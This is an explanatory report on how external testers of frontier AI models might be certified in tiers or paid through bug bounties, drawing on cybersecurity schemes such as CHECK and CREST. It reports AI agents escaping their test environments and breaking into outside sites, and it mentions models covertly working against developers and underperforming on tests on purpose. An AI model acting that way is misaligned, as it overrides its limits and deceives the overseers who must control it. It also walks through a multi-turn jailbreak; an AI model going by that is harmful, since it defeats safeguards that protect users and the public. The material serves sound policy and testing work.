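# Certifying AI red-teamers in tiers, and bug bounties for AI models

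## What external testers of AI models do, and two ways to organise them

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, with its owner's permission. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) do much of this with their own staff, but they also give access to external testers (people or organisations outside the company). Someone has to decide which outsiders to trust, how much to show them and how to pay them. Cybersecurity has dealt with the same problem for decades and offers two solutions. One is certification, in which a third party examines testers in advance and confirms that they meet a stated standard, often at one of several grades, or tiers. The other is the bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report valid flaws within published limits.

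### Red-teaming, benchmarks and audits

The term "red team" comes from American war games, in which the red team played the enemy against a "blue team". Computer security specialists borrowed it for people who try to break into a network the way a real intruder would, and AI developers borrowed it from them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and found that the term's meaning had become less clear as it moved between fields. A red team testing a network either gets in or doesn't, but people still disagree about what counts as breaking a language model.

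Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot on a frontier model and has told it never to reveal the murderer in a new detective novel. A red-teamer asks who the murderer is, then asks for a study guide for people who have finished the book, and the chatbot refuses both times. Next she asks it to play the author in a radio interview. She then asks about one suspect per message, and only whether that suspect has an alibi. After six messages, only one suspect remains. That sequence of messages is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. Because the same model can answer the same message differently from one run to the next, she repeats the sequence in twenty new conversations. It works in fourteen, and she sends the publisher the exact wording and the count.

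In a serious exercise the secret might be a route to a nerve agent, and the steps are much the same. The slow approach has a counterpart too. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a model may respond properly at first and then give harmful information once a user has gradually shifted the context. Judging the result takes more expertise, though, because anyone with the book can check the name of a murderer, while only a chemist can say whether a recipe would work.

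*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a text from the first year or so of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways its experts red-team a model. They may take a scenario with fairly fixed steps, such as a particular crime, and see how much the model helps with each step. Or they may start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explore how far the model can get. Both approaches take a lot of human time, so red-teaming covered fewer subjects than the institute's automated tests, and the experts usually ran each scenario only once.

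Red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness, but failed attacks are much weaker evidence that it has none, because the next attacker may think of something else. CSET therefore treats red-team results as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions and warns against reading them as an assurance of safety.

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, like a school examination, so scores are comparable and new models are easy to add. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, worked with a US government centre to make DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that experts chose because the answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested roughly 30 models, which got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The questions don't adapt to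 a model's answers, as a red-teamer's questions do, and a benchmark will miss problems its writers didn't think of. The AI Security Institute planned to run automated tests first, within days, then follow up worrying results with more manual work, up to several weeks of full expert red-teaming.

An audit of a company's practices may not involve attacking a model. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by the developer Anthropic in 2025, its staff checked the company's claims about risk by reading unredacted internal material, sending the company written questions and interviewing key employees. A model can resist every jailbreak in a test even though its developer is careless about who can copy it or switch off its monitoring, and only a review of the company will reveal this.

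People in the field use "red-teaming" loosely. CSET notes that many use it interchangeably with capability elicitation, which is finding out what a model can do at its best. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it more narrowly as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. Taken literally, that definition would exclude the specialist teams inside Google DeepMind, whose work Google also calls red-teaming. The definition matters to anyone drafting a certification scheme, because breaking safeguards, measuring abilities and judging a company's paperwork require different people.

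### Who does the testing

Business Standard reports that much of the testing still happens inside AI companies. In-house teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can find a weakness during training and change the safeguards before release.

The British and American governments both run prominent institutes that evaluate AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute has been building its team of evaluators since November 2023. It tests models before release, in cooperation with their developers, and also afterwards. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now CAISSI, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and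 leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, giving priority to cyber, biological and chemical risks. According to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, on Head Topics, the centre has a budget of $10 million a year, has no permanent director and has stopped releasing its regular assessments. That report is a repost, so it should be treated with some caution.

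Outside government the list is short, and the same names keep coming up. In 2025 OpenAI named its outside testers for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a questionnaire on company safety practice: the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In November 2026 it chose four organisations for longer work inside the company, and METR and Apollo were among them again. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

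- Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

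Not much of this is red-teaming in the sense of the detective novel. "External tester" has become a broad job description.

Anthropic also works with METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Academics often test models that anyone can use or download. Some can also join government work, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page offers guest-researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal jobs. Testers don't always need an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that was done without company involvement. But outsiders depend on the developer for access to unreleased models and for any information about how it trained its models.

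### Certification, accreditation, registration and vetting

Official schemes for testers use several terms that are easy to confuse. A hypothetical chemist, Ines, has left her university to test whether models will help people make poisons.

*Certification* is a formal finding by a third party that a tester meets a stated standard. For example, an examining body might give a tester three days with a practice model whose weaknesses the examiners already know, and certify her if she finds enough of them and reports them properly.

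*Accreditation* is an authority's recognition that a body is competent to test, inspect or certify. Here the authority looks at the examiners, including who wrote the practical test, who marks it and whether a candidate can appeal. Ines may never deal with the accreditor, but without one she could have bought her certificate from a body whose competence nobody had checked. If she later founds a testing laboratory, the laboratory could seek its own accreditation.

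*Registration* is entry on an official list. Ines might fill in a form and declare who pays her, after which the state publishes her name and declaration. Registration need not test skill, though a careless reader of the register could easily assume that it did. California enacted a registry of AI evaluators in 2026, along with a separate law on standards for the organisations that employ them.

In *vetting for access*, whoever holds the model decides who may test it. Even if Ines has a certificate from an accredited body and a place on the register, the developer can turn her away because she owns shares in a competitor, keeps her notes on an unsecured laptop, or embarrassed the developer with her last report.

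AI developers currently vet their external testers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic has set out for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. METR, the only evaluator at the highest level, has access much like an employee's. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has also said that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. This list resembles the outline of a certification standard, but only expertise and independence are properties of the tester. The developer has to grant access and freedom to publish, and a tester cannot gain them by passing an examination. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look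 independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams.

Certifying a tester is also different from certifying a model. In its write-up of early lessons, the AI Security Institute said the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Ines could hold the highest grade available and still be unable to assure anyone that a model is safe.

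### Checking the tester or checking the result

Certification checks testers before they start work, while a bounty checks what they find. Once Ines is certified, a developer gives her access and typically pays her a fee for her three weeks, whether or not she finds anything. With a bounty, the company publishes a scope, which lists the systems, flaws and methods it permits and rewards, and Ines sends in a jailbreak. Staff then triage the incoming reports, which means sorting them, reproducing them, and judging whether each is valid and how severe it is. If her report passes, the company pays her, but if a seventeen-year-old with no qualifications had sent the same report first, it would have paid the teenager instead. A company can also restrict a bounty to invited testers, so that it checks both the testers and their findings. Under either arrangement, testers will want a safe harbour,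 a promise that nobody will punish good-faith testing that follows the rules.

Certification, unlike a bug bounty, makes sense if an examiner can recognise a good tester in advance and if passing the examination predicts success on the next model. That requires some agreement about what good testing is, and participants in the CSET workshop acknowledged that no best practices existed for red-teaming. The subject must also be narrow enough to examine, and one certificate could hardly cover all the expertise that AI evaluation needs. Guidelines written by Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, call for experts in fields ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

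A bounty makes sense if skill is scattered among people no examiner would have picked. The company needs only to make an offer they will see, not to know where they are. But it has to assume that capable people will work without knowing whether they'll be paid, and that their access is enough to find the important flaws.

Verification is, I think it fair to say, where the models divide most sharply.

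The publisher's staff can verify a bounty report without knowing who sent it, by typing in the six messages and seeing the murderer's name. But if Ines spends three weeks on a model and finds no jailbreak, they have nothing to reproduce, and how much her result should reassure anyone depends on how good she is and how hard she tried. The same is true of a reviewer's judgement on confidential documents, which outside readers cannot repeat. The case for checking the tester is therefore stronger when the result is "we looked and found nothing" than when it is a working attack.

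AI blurs this division somewhat. Confirming a jailbreak that works in fourteen runs out of twenty takes more effort than checking a single demonstration, and someone has to decide whether the answer it produced is dangerous. In the DualChem work, models' ratings of how severe a question was differed significantly from experts' ratings. That is a reason to doubt that a company could leave this part of triage to a model, so a bounty that attracts many reports about chemistry still needs chemists to assess them.

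Secrecy, however, is a reason to vet testers before they start. Anyone can attack a public chatbot, so its owner risks little by accepting reports from strangers. But OpenAI's assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data, and no company will publish those for a bug bounty. People who handle such material need some form of clearance first, even if every flaw they find would be easy to verify.

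### Why the choice became pressing in 2026

During 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites. The heads of leading AI companies then promised independent evaluation, and several companies repeated the promise in a White House accord. Demand for trusted outside evaluators grew faster than agreement on who qualified. By September, some evaluators were being attacked for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators, and that nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access in October. OpenAI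 announced its four assessors in November, on terms that looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies chose their own evaluators, which experts who spoke to Reuters named as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

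## How cybersecurity certifies its testers

When OpenAI and Anthropic picked their outside evaluators in 2026, there was no recognised qualification they could ask for. By contrast, a British ministry that wants someone to attack a classified network must use a government-approved company, which must send people with professional titles and security clearances. These people are penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission to find out how a real intruder could do it.

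The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs the approval scheme, called CHECK. According to *A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025), published by a testing firm, CHECK is mandatory for government and public-sector systems with classified data, but any organisation can buy a CHECK test.

### Two grades of tester

A tester has to satisfy several organisations in turn. CREST, a British non-profit, and The Cyber Scheme each set examinations. CREST tells candidates that a pass "merely demonstrates technical competence". The UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, awards titles to people who can also show experience and ethical conduct. NCSC then decides who may do CHECK work.

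| | CHECK Team Member | CHECK Team Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Professional title | Practitioner | Principal or Chartered |
| CREST examination | CRT | CCT INF (infrastructure) or CCT APP (web applications) |
| Minimum clearance | Security Check (SC) | Security Check (SC) |
| Role | Helps a team leader with the test | Leads the team and writes the report |

Under NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), a leader must also be a permanent employee of the company and have a record of satisfactory work for customers. Each test has one primary leader, who is responsible for the team's behaviour, stays reachable throughout and signs the report. The primary leader must be qualified in the kind of test the customer is buying. According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)* page, anyone who wants to lead both infrastructure and web application tests must pass an examination in each.

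CHECK team members and leaders need the same minimum clearance, so a tester's grade doesn't determine how much they may see. A customer with more sensitive systems can insist on a higher clearance. Promotion from member to leader brings responsibility for other people's work. CHECK separates access from responsibility, which is relevant to anyone designing tiers for AI testers, because someone can be a brilliant attacker or a trustworthy manager without being both.

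### The practical examination

CREST aims its CCT INF examination at people with roughly five or six years' experience, though it sets no entry requirements. The written part starts with an hour of multiple-choice questions. Candidates then spend two hours on a scenario in which they may have to plan a test, weigh the risks and write up findings for a client. In the three-hour practical part, each candidate attacks a separate copy of a network with known weaknesses. Software marks the practical, while human assessors mark the scenario. Candidates need two thirds of the marks in each of the three components.

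The practical has four sections worth 30 marks each and one worth 60. A pass certifies a good total but not competence in every section. Although it's unlikely, someone could score nothing in the largest section, get everything else right and pass with 120 out of 180.

Until 2024, candidates sat the practical in hotels and brought their own laptops and tools. They now use a supplied machine at one of more than 1,000 test centres, although they can upload files beforehand. This makes the exam fairer and much easier to run at scale, but less realistic, because working testers choose their own tools.

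Software can mark the practical because the examiners already know the weaknesses, but this also makes the exam's content worth stealing. In August 2020, CREST learned that files about its exams had appeared on Dropbox and GitHub. PortSwigger's *CREST investigation holds NCC Group responsible amid cheating scandal* reports that investigators considered 25 of the hundreds of files problematic, and that CREST held the security company NCC Group "vicariously responsible" for the employees involved. NCC Group (2021) responded that the conduct dated from about 2012 to 2014 and that the investigation had found no evidence that any of its candidates gained an unfair advantage. CREST's investigation took a year, and NCSC carried out its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* reports that some people were unhappy that the perpetrators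 had gone largely unpunished.

### What NCSC checks besides skill

Companies have to qualify too. The Cyber Scheme's *The CHECK Scheme* (2025) lists the entry requirements, which include two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader. Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate of basic security, must cover every system that holds customer data. NCSC also looks for convictions for offences such as fraud, checks the company's credit rating and may investigate its background.

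NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) advises customers to confirm testers' clearances themselves and not to treat CHECK membership as proof that a company poses no security risk. NCSC has not assessed any member's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as those that run industrial plant. A power company therefore has to make its own enquiries, even though every member is an approved penetration tester.

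NCSC also regulates the work itself, because a capable tester can still do a lazy test. The testers and the customer first agree which systems to attack and which threats to imitate. The testers must then look for all obvious weaknesses within those limits. On a computer network, they have to map the machines, find weaknesses, exploit them and see what an intruder could do next. They may use automated scanners, but their report fails the standard if it relies heavily on scanner output that they haven't interpreted. They must also state in the report what was out of bounds and any other restrictions the customer imposed.

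These rules matter most when a test finds nothing, because the customer can still see where the testers looked and knows they were supposed to follow a set method. AI red-teamers have no agreed method.

Companies send NCSC their reports on systems below the SECRET classification, and NCSC examines a random sample. Some customers are uncomfortable with this, so NCSC promises never to use the reports to name and shame an organisation. According to *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme* (Cradduck, 2025), the sampling showed that too many reports were still "tool output dumps". Those reports came from approved companies with qualified staff, so the entry requirements had not been enough to ensure good work.

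### Renewal and removal

Testers must pass a recognised exam every three years to keep their professional title. They will also have to complete 75 hours of professional development in that time, though the Council was still working out the details when CREST described the rule. Team leaders go to at least two NCSC events a year, and their companies must carry out CHECK tests regularly.

Insiders disagree about how renewal works. CREST tells title holders to keep a valid examination certificate at all times. Cradduck says that a certificate that was valid when the tester applied for the title counts for the next three years, even if it expires in the meantime, though he admits there is "still some grey area". A certification scheme for AI testers could avoid this confusion by giving the certificate and the title the same expiry date.

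The rules for removing a tester are vaguer still. NCSC's standard contains no procedure for striking off an individual, although Cradduck warns that a primary team leader whose reports fall short could lose CHECK status. CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025) does set one out. Either a client or CREST itself can complain about a tester. Two CREST managers investigate and send the tester their initial view, and the tester replies with evidence. They may then agree a list of corrections with deadlines, or CREST may recommend revoking the qualification. In that case the tester can appeal to CREST's International Council, and the managers who made the original decision take no part.

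CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. It keeps investigations confidential, except that it tells third parties about a revocation when it thinks this is necessary. Buyers therefore have little way to judge how often testers misbehave. CREST asks the accused tester to agree to the procedure before it begins, but doesn't explain what happens if the tester refuses.

### When the supervisor sets the rules

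The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test whether a bank would notice a determined attacker, which an ordinary penetration test may not reveal. Specialists in threat intelligence first work out who would attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers against the bank's live systems, while most of its staff don't know about the test. The bank hires and pays both teams, but it has to choose companies that CREST has accredited for this work, and senior members of the teams need specialist certificates.

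Higher tiers can build on lower ones, as one of those certificates does. The examination for simulated-attack specialists doesn't retest core infrastructure skills, so CREST requires candidates to hold a current CCT INF certificate. If that certificate expires, CREST suspends the specialist one.

In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for similar tests. It has no central examination for testers. The bank being tested chooses them according to published criteria, and a team from the authority follows the test. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has made such tests compulsory for the most important financial firms, normally at least once every three years. External testers need expertise, a good reputation, professional indemnity insurance and independent assurance that they manage the risks of testing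 properly. They must also either be certified by an accreditation body or adhere to a formal code of conduct. More detailed EU rules call for a team manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each.

References and years of service are hard to fake and quick to check, so they appeal to a supervisor who doesn't want to run an examination. They work less well in a young field. A rule that AI red-teamers must have spent five years attacking language models would exclude nearly everyone, including many of the best.

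### Certifying people, accrediting organisations

American schemes rely more on approved organisations. FedRAMP authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive information. In both, an outside assessor compares a supplier's security with a list of required measures. This can include technical testing, but much of the work is reading documents, interviewing staff and checking that safeguards exist and work. Such an assessment is more like METR's review of Anthropic's risk report than an attempt to jailbreak a model.

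Certifying people and accrediting organisations come under different international standards. ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people, including whether their examinations are fair and measure the right skills, whether trainers are kept separate from examiners, and how the bodies handle appeals and withdraw certificates. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories. An accreditor examines a laboratory's methods, equipment, staff and records, then lists the specific tests the laboratory is competent to perform.

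A certified tester who changes jobs keeps the certificate, while the laboratory keeps its accreditation as long as its remaining staff can still do the listed tests properly. Laboratory accreditation also requires a settled test method. A laboratory that runs a fixed set of chemistry questions through a model could probably write its method down, but a red-teamer who keeps inventing new attacks could not.

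FedRAMP's assessors have worked under a third standard, ISO/IEC 17020, which is for inspection bodies and leaves more room for professional judgement. CMMC checks both organisations and individuals. Its assessment companies must meet ISO/IEC 17020, and the body that certifies their individual assessors must meet ISO/IEC 17024. Checking both looks like a better starting point for AI red-teaming than laboratory accreditation alone, because the results depend heavily on individual testers' judgement and the organisation has to keep the model's secrets.

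CREST's use of the word "accreditation" can mislead. Its *Complaints Handling Process* (2026) defines accreditation as passing a CREST audit of a company's quality processes, data handling and technical methods. This is a useful check, but it isn't accreditation under the ISO standards, which in Britain is the job of the national accreditation body, UKAS.

### RAND's review of American security regimes

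The most direct attempt to draw lessons for AI from schemes like these comes from the research organisation RAND. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how to get AI developers to protect their models from theft and misuse. The researchers studied compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed the literature. They count seven regimes, though one of their tables also includes an eighth, FedRAMP. The study is about the security of AI companies, not the skill of AI testers, but every regime it covers needed a way to decide whose claims to trust.

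The clearest lesson is that companies are poor judges of their own compliance. The US Department of Defense initially let contractors attest that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019, audits of a sample found contractors that lacked multifactor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department now requires many contractors to be assessed by a third party. Regulators enforcing the US health privacy law also relied mainly on self-assessment in its early years, then began auditing a sample of organisations and found widespread non-compliance.

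However, independent checks need enough people to carry them out. FedRAMP struggled to process the growing number of cloud companies seeking authorisation, and some agencies avoided the delays by using unauthorised services. The office that enforces the health privacy law lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. A certification scheme for AI testers could fail in the same way if developers had a model ready for release and the few certified testers were all busy.

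Rules also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security didn't review or update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than ten years, and some plants came to regard it as irrelevant. Detailed rules are easier to follow and enforce, but several people told the RAND team that such rules were too rigid or encouraged box-ticking. More flexible rules require skilled reviewers and burden small organisations, which matters if university groups are to compete with consultancies for certificates.

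Mitch and colleagues sketch four options for AI developers, from government-enforced security standards to voluntary cooperation. They expect government enforcement to achieve the most security and impose the greatest burden. They rate certification by an industry consortium medium to low on security because companies would have little reason to join. These ratings are judgements, as the team had too little public data on how secure the regulated organisations were to reach firm conclusions about which approach works best.

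### Do certified testers find more?

There is very little evidence on whether certified testers find more flaws than uncertified ones. The audits that RAND describes show that an independent check catches failures that self-assessment misses, but they don't compare certified checkers with uncertified ones. To settle the question, someone would have to give both groups the same system with planted flaws, allow them equal time and count what each group found. No such trial seems to have been published for penetration testers, although CREST's examination network would be a reasonable place to run one.

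In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 freelance developers to search the same web application's code for security flaws. None of them found every confirmed flaw, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily better at finding them. This counts against using years of experience as a substitute for a practical test, though the result may not apply to professionals attacking a live network.

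Researchers have run something close to the right experiment on automated tools. Companies that handle payment cards must follow an industry security standard, PCI DSS, and many use approved scanners to show that they do. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020, cited by Mitch and colleagues) built an online shop in which they could switch 35 flaws on and off, and had six scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the scanning guidelines, and shops with serious flaws could still get a certificate. Approval was a weaker sign of what a scanner could find than customers probably assumed.

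The American retailer Target was certified as compliant with the same card standard in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. In November, criminals used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter Target's network. They then took about 40 million payment card numbers. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee concluded in 2014 that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings and had not properly isolated its most sensitive systems.

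The breach alone doesn't justify blaming the assessor. An assessment covers a set of requirements at a particular time, and no assessor in September could have known that Target's staff would fail to act on alarms in November. But the assessor should have caught the poor isolation of sensitive systems if it already existed in September and fell within the standard. Deciding whether it did would require the assessment report and the evidence behind it.

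In 2009 a senior Visa executive said that no company had yet been found compliant with the payment card industry's security standard at the time it was breached. If investigators always find afterwards that the victim had broken a rule, no breach can count as evidence against the standard or the people who certify companies under it.

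## Designing tiers for AI red-teamers

No government appears to certify AI red-teamers in tiers. Singapore has come closest, with a scheme for companies that test AI products. Businesses that wanted outsiders to jailbreak a product before release had no clear definition of a qualified testing firm, according to the country's Economic Development Board (EDB, 2026). Singapore launched the scheme on 14 October 2026 alongside two other safety measures (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026).

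AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, accredits testing companies under its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It checks that a company can do the specific kinds of testing it claims to do, and looks at its track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*, the first five accredited companies include the accountancy firm PwC, and the agency's chief executive stressed that accreditation doesn't mean a company can do every type of testing. The scheme has no published grades. It covers applications built on generative AI, such as a bank's chatbot, but not unreleased frontier models.

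CREST now accredits companies for security testing of generative AI, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports. Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together, according to SecurityBrief. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes another CREST accreditation, held by ten companies, that recognises responsible use of AI in ordinary penetration tests. Buyers could easily confuse the two. Britain's government has set up a consortium to build a profession of independent AI checkers, but WiredGov reports that the consortium will work on a code of ethics and a skills framework before certification. California's law sets standards for organisations but does not set grades of tester.

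### People, organisations or both

Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can read testers' impressive LinkedIn profiles but can't tell whether they have ever done the work. Accrediting companies only partly solves this, because a company could earn accreditation with two excellent testers and then send a client three new graduates. If a scheme certifies only individuals, a skilled freelancer could still keep the password to an unreleased model on a shared home computer.

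*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme that links the certification of individuals to the accreditation of organisations. Individuals would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add endorsements in specialist subjects. Organisations would earn accreditation partly through their certified staff and partly through their quality management. People without certificates could still do limited jobs, such as technical analysis, and learn from the work.

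If a laboratory's tier depends partly on its certified staff, the scheme needs rules for when those people leave. Suppose a laboratory earns its tier with three certified biologists and two of them resign. A sensible scheme might give it 60 days to replace them. In that time, it could finish existing work but not start new projects. The departing biologists' access to models should end on the day they leave, because that access depended on the laboratory's secure equipment as well as their skill.

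Someone also has to assign the tiers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares three candidates for the similar job of deciding who may use which AI systems. Developers can act quickly, but nobody independent verifies their decisions. Regulators have more authority but are slow and draw coarse distinctions. The proposal favours an independent evaluation body that publishes its criteria and the evidence each tier requires. For red-teamers, such a body would also prevent a developer from demoting a tester who had embarrassed the company.

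### One general grade or several fields

Ines, the hypothetical chemist, would lack the expertise to judge whether an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) could break into a hospital's network. Chemistry also wouldn't help her find out whether a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which mostly requires designing good experiments. A single general certificate would be simple for buyers to understand, but it would have to ignore most of these differences in skills.

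The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, gives an example of why the fields matter. Some jailbreaks use alternative notations for chemical compounds, and a tester who doesn't know chemistry may never think to try them. The Forum also says that people with deep knowledge of AI who also know a subject such as biosecurity are rare. A scheme that requires every tester to have both would therefore include very few biologists.

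A short common examination with separate endorsements for cyber, biology and chemistry, agents, and deception looks more practical. The common part would cover how models behave, how to record an experiment so that others can repeat it, and how to run one safely. Ines could take that and the chemistry endorsement, then work alongside someone good at jailbreaks. But some endorsements would attract only a few dozen candidates a year, so examiners would struggle to judge whether one year's paper was harder than the last, and they'd probably know most of the candidates.

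### What a planted-flaw examination can measure

Suppose the examiners give each candidate a practice model with 20 planted flaws and set the pass mark at 14. A candidate finds each flaw with probability p, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding another. The probability of passing is the sum, for every k from 14 to 20, of

C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flaws from 20. The table also gives the results for an examination twice as long with the same pass mark of 70%.

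| Chance of finding each flaw | Passes with 14 of 20 | Passes with 28 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 61% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 91% | 96% |

The 20-flaw version separates a weak tester from a strong one quite well, but the certificate will still mislead buyers if most candidates are weak. If 80 candidates each have a 50% chance of finding a given flaw and 20 have an 80% chance, about five of the weak ones and 18 of the strong ones would pass. Roughly a fifth of certificate holders would then have only a 50% chance of finding a given flaw. Resits make this worse, because a candidate with a 60% chance of finding a given flaw has a 58% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

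The calculation also assumes that the flaws are unrelated, and examiners could easily choose related ones by mistake. If the 20 flaws are really four tricks used five times each, a candidate who knows a trick finds all five of its flaws and one who doesn't finds none. Passing then requires knowing three of the four tricks. Someone who knows each trick with probability 0.5 now passes 31% of the time, and someone at 0.8 only 82%. Examiners should also deduct marks for false alarms, or candidates will report everything that looks odd.

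Passing an exam with planted flaws may be a poor predictor of how someone will do on next year's model. Examiners can plant only flaws they have thought of, while developers hire outsiders largely to find flaws nobody has thought of. A model trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase may also show signs of tampering that natural weaknesses don't produce. Preparation courses will teach the known tricks, many of which developers will have already fixed. Examiners also have little theory to draw on. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, acknowledges that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

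To find out whether its examination predicts skill at red-teaming, an examining body could let everyone who takes it, including those who fail, test the next few models released, and count the valid and serious flaws each person finds. If high scorers find no more than low scorers, the body should replace the examination. Until someone has done this, examiners can only guess whether passing reflects the skills that matter.

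### The certificates already on sale

Several private companies already sell AI red-teaming certificates. Fathom says existing AI testing credentials "often prove very little", though they vary considerably.

OffSec, a security training company, has one of the more demanding examinations. Candidates for its OSAI+ certificate spend 24 hours breaking into a simulated company that uses AI systems, while a supervisor watches remotely, and then have another 24 hours to submit their documentation. The course is for experienced cybersecurity professionals. The certificate would be reasonable evidence for a cyber endorsement, but it would not show that the holder can judge whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

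Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* also has a 24-hour practical examination, on jailbreaks, defences and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). It costs $299, or $1,199 with a course and a second attempt. On the 20-flaw examination above, a second attempt would raise the chance of passing for a candidate at 0.6 from 25% to 44%. The company both marks the examination and sells preparation for it, which the international standard for certifying people cautions against. It lists no background check among the requirements.

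CARTO, from the research project Failure-First, has two tiers. The lower one takes about 20 hours of self-study. For the higher one, candidates carry out a 48-hour assessment, write a report and defend their methods. The syllabus includes ethics and the responsible disclosure of flaws. But when Failure-First's *CARTO* announced the programme, the marking scheme was unfinished and the project was still looking for ten people to try the lower tier. Failure-First also reports that its methods for grading models' answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.126, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is a problem for anyone marking this kind of work, because graders who disagree about whether a model has given harmful help can't reliably mark a candidate's claim that it has.

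Other certificates require less. Tonex's *Certified AI Agent Red Team Professional (CAART) Certification Program* takes two days. ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, recommends three days' training for a certificate in AI testing that includes red-teaming as one topic. Another self-paced course, for a "Certified AI Red Team Operator", appears in CISA's training catalogue, but the listing doesn't mean the US government certifies people who complete it.

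None of these sellers seems to have published evidence that people who pass find more flaws in new models than people who fail. A tiered scheme could accept the better practical exams as part of the evidence for its lower tiers, but it would still have to check a tester's background and security, and how safely they work.

### Containing the test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete a task. Soon afterwards, Anthropic, Meta and Google said their AI had also hacked other organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. In September, the Australian government said OpenAI's agents had entered a government health statistics site without permission in June and taken public and non-public files, Lianhe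 Zaobao reports.

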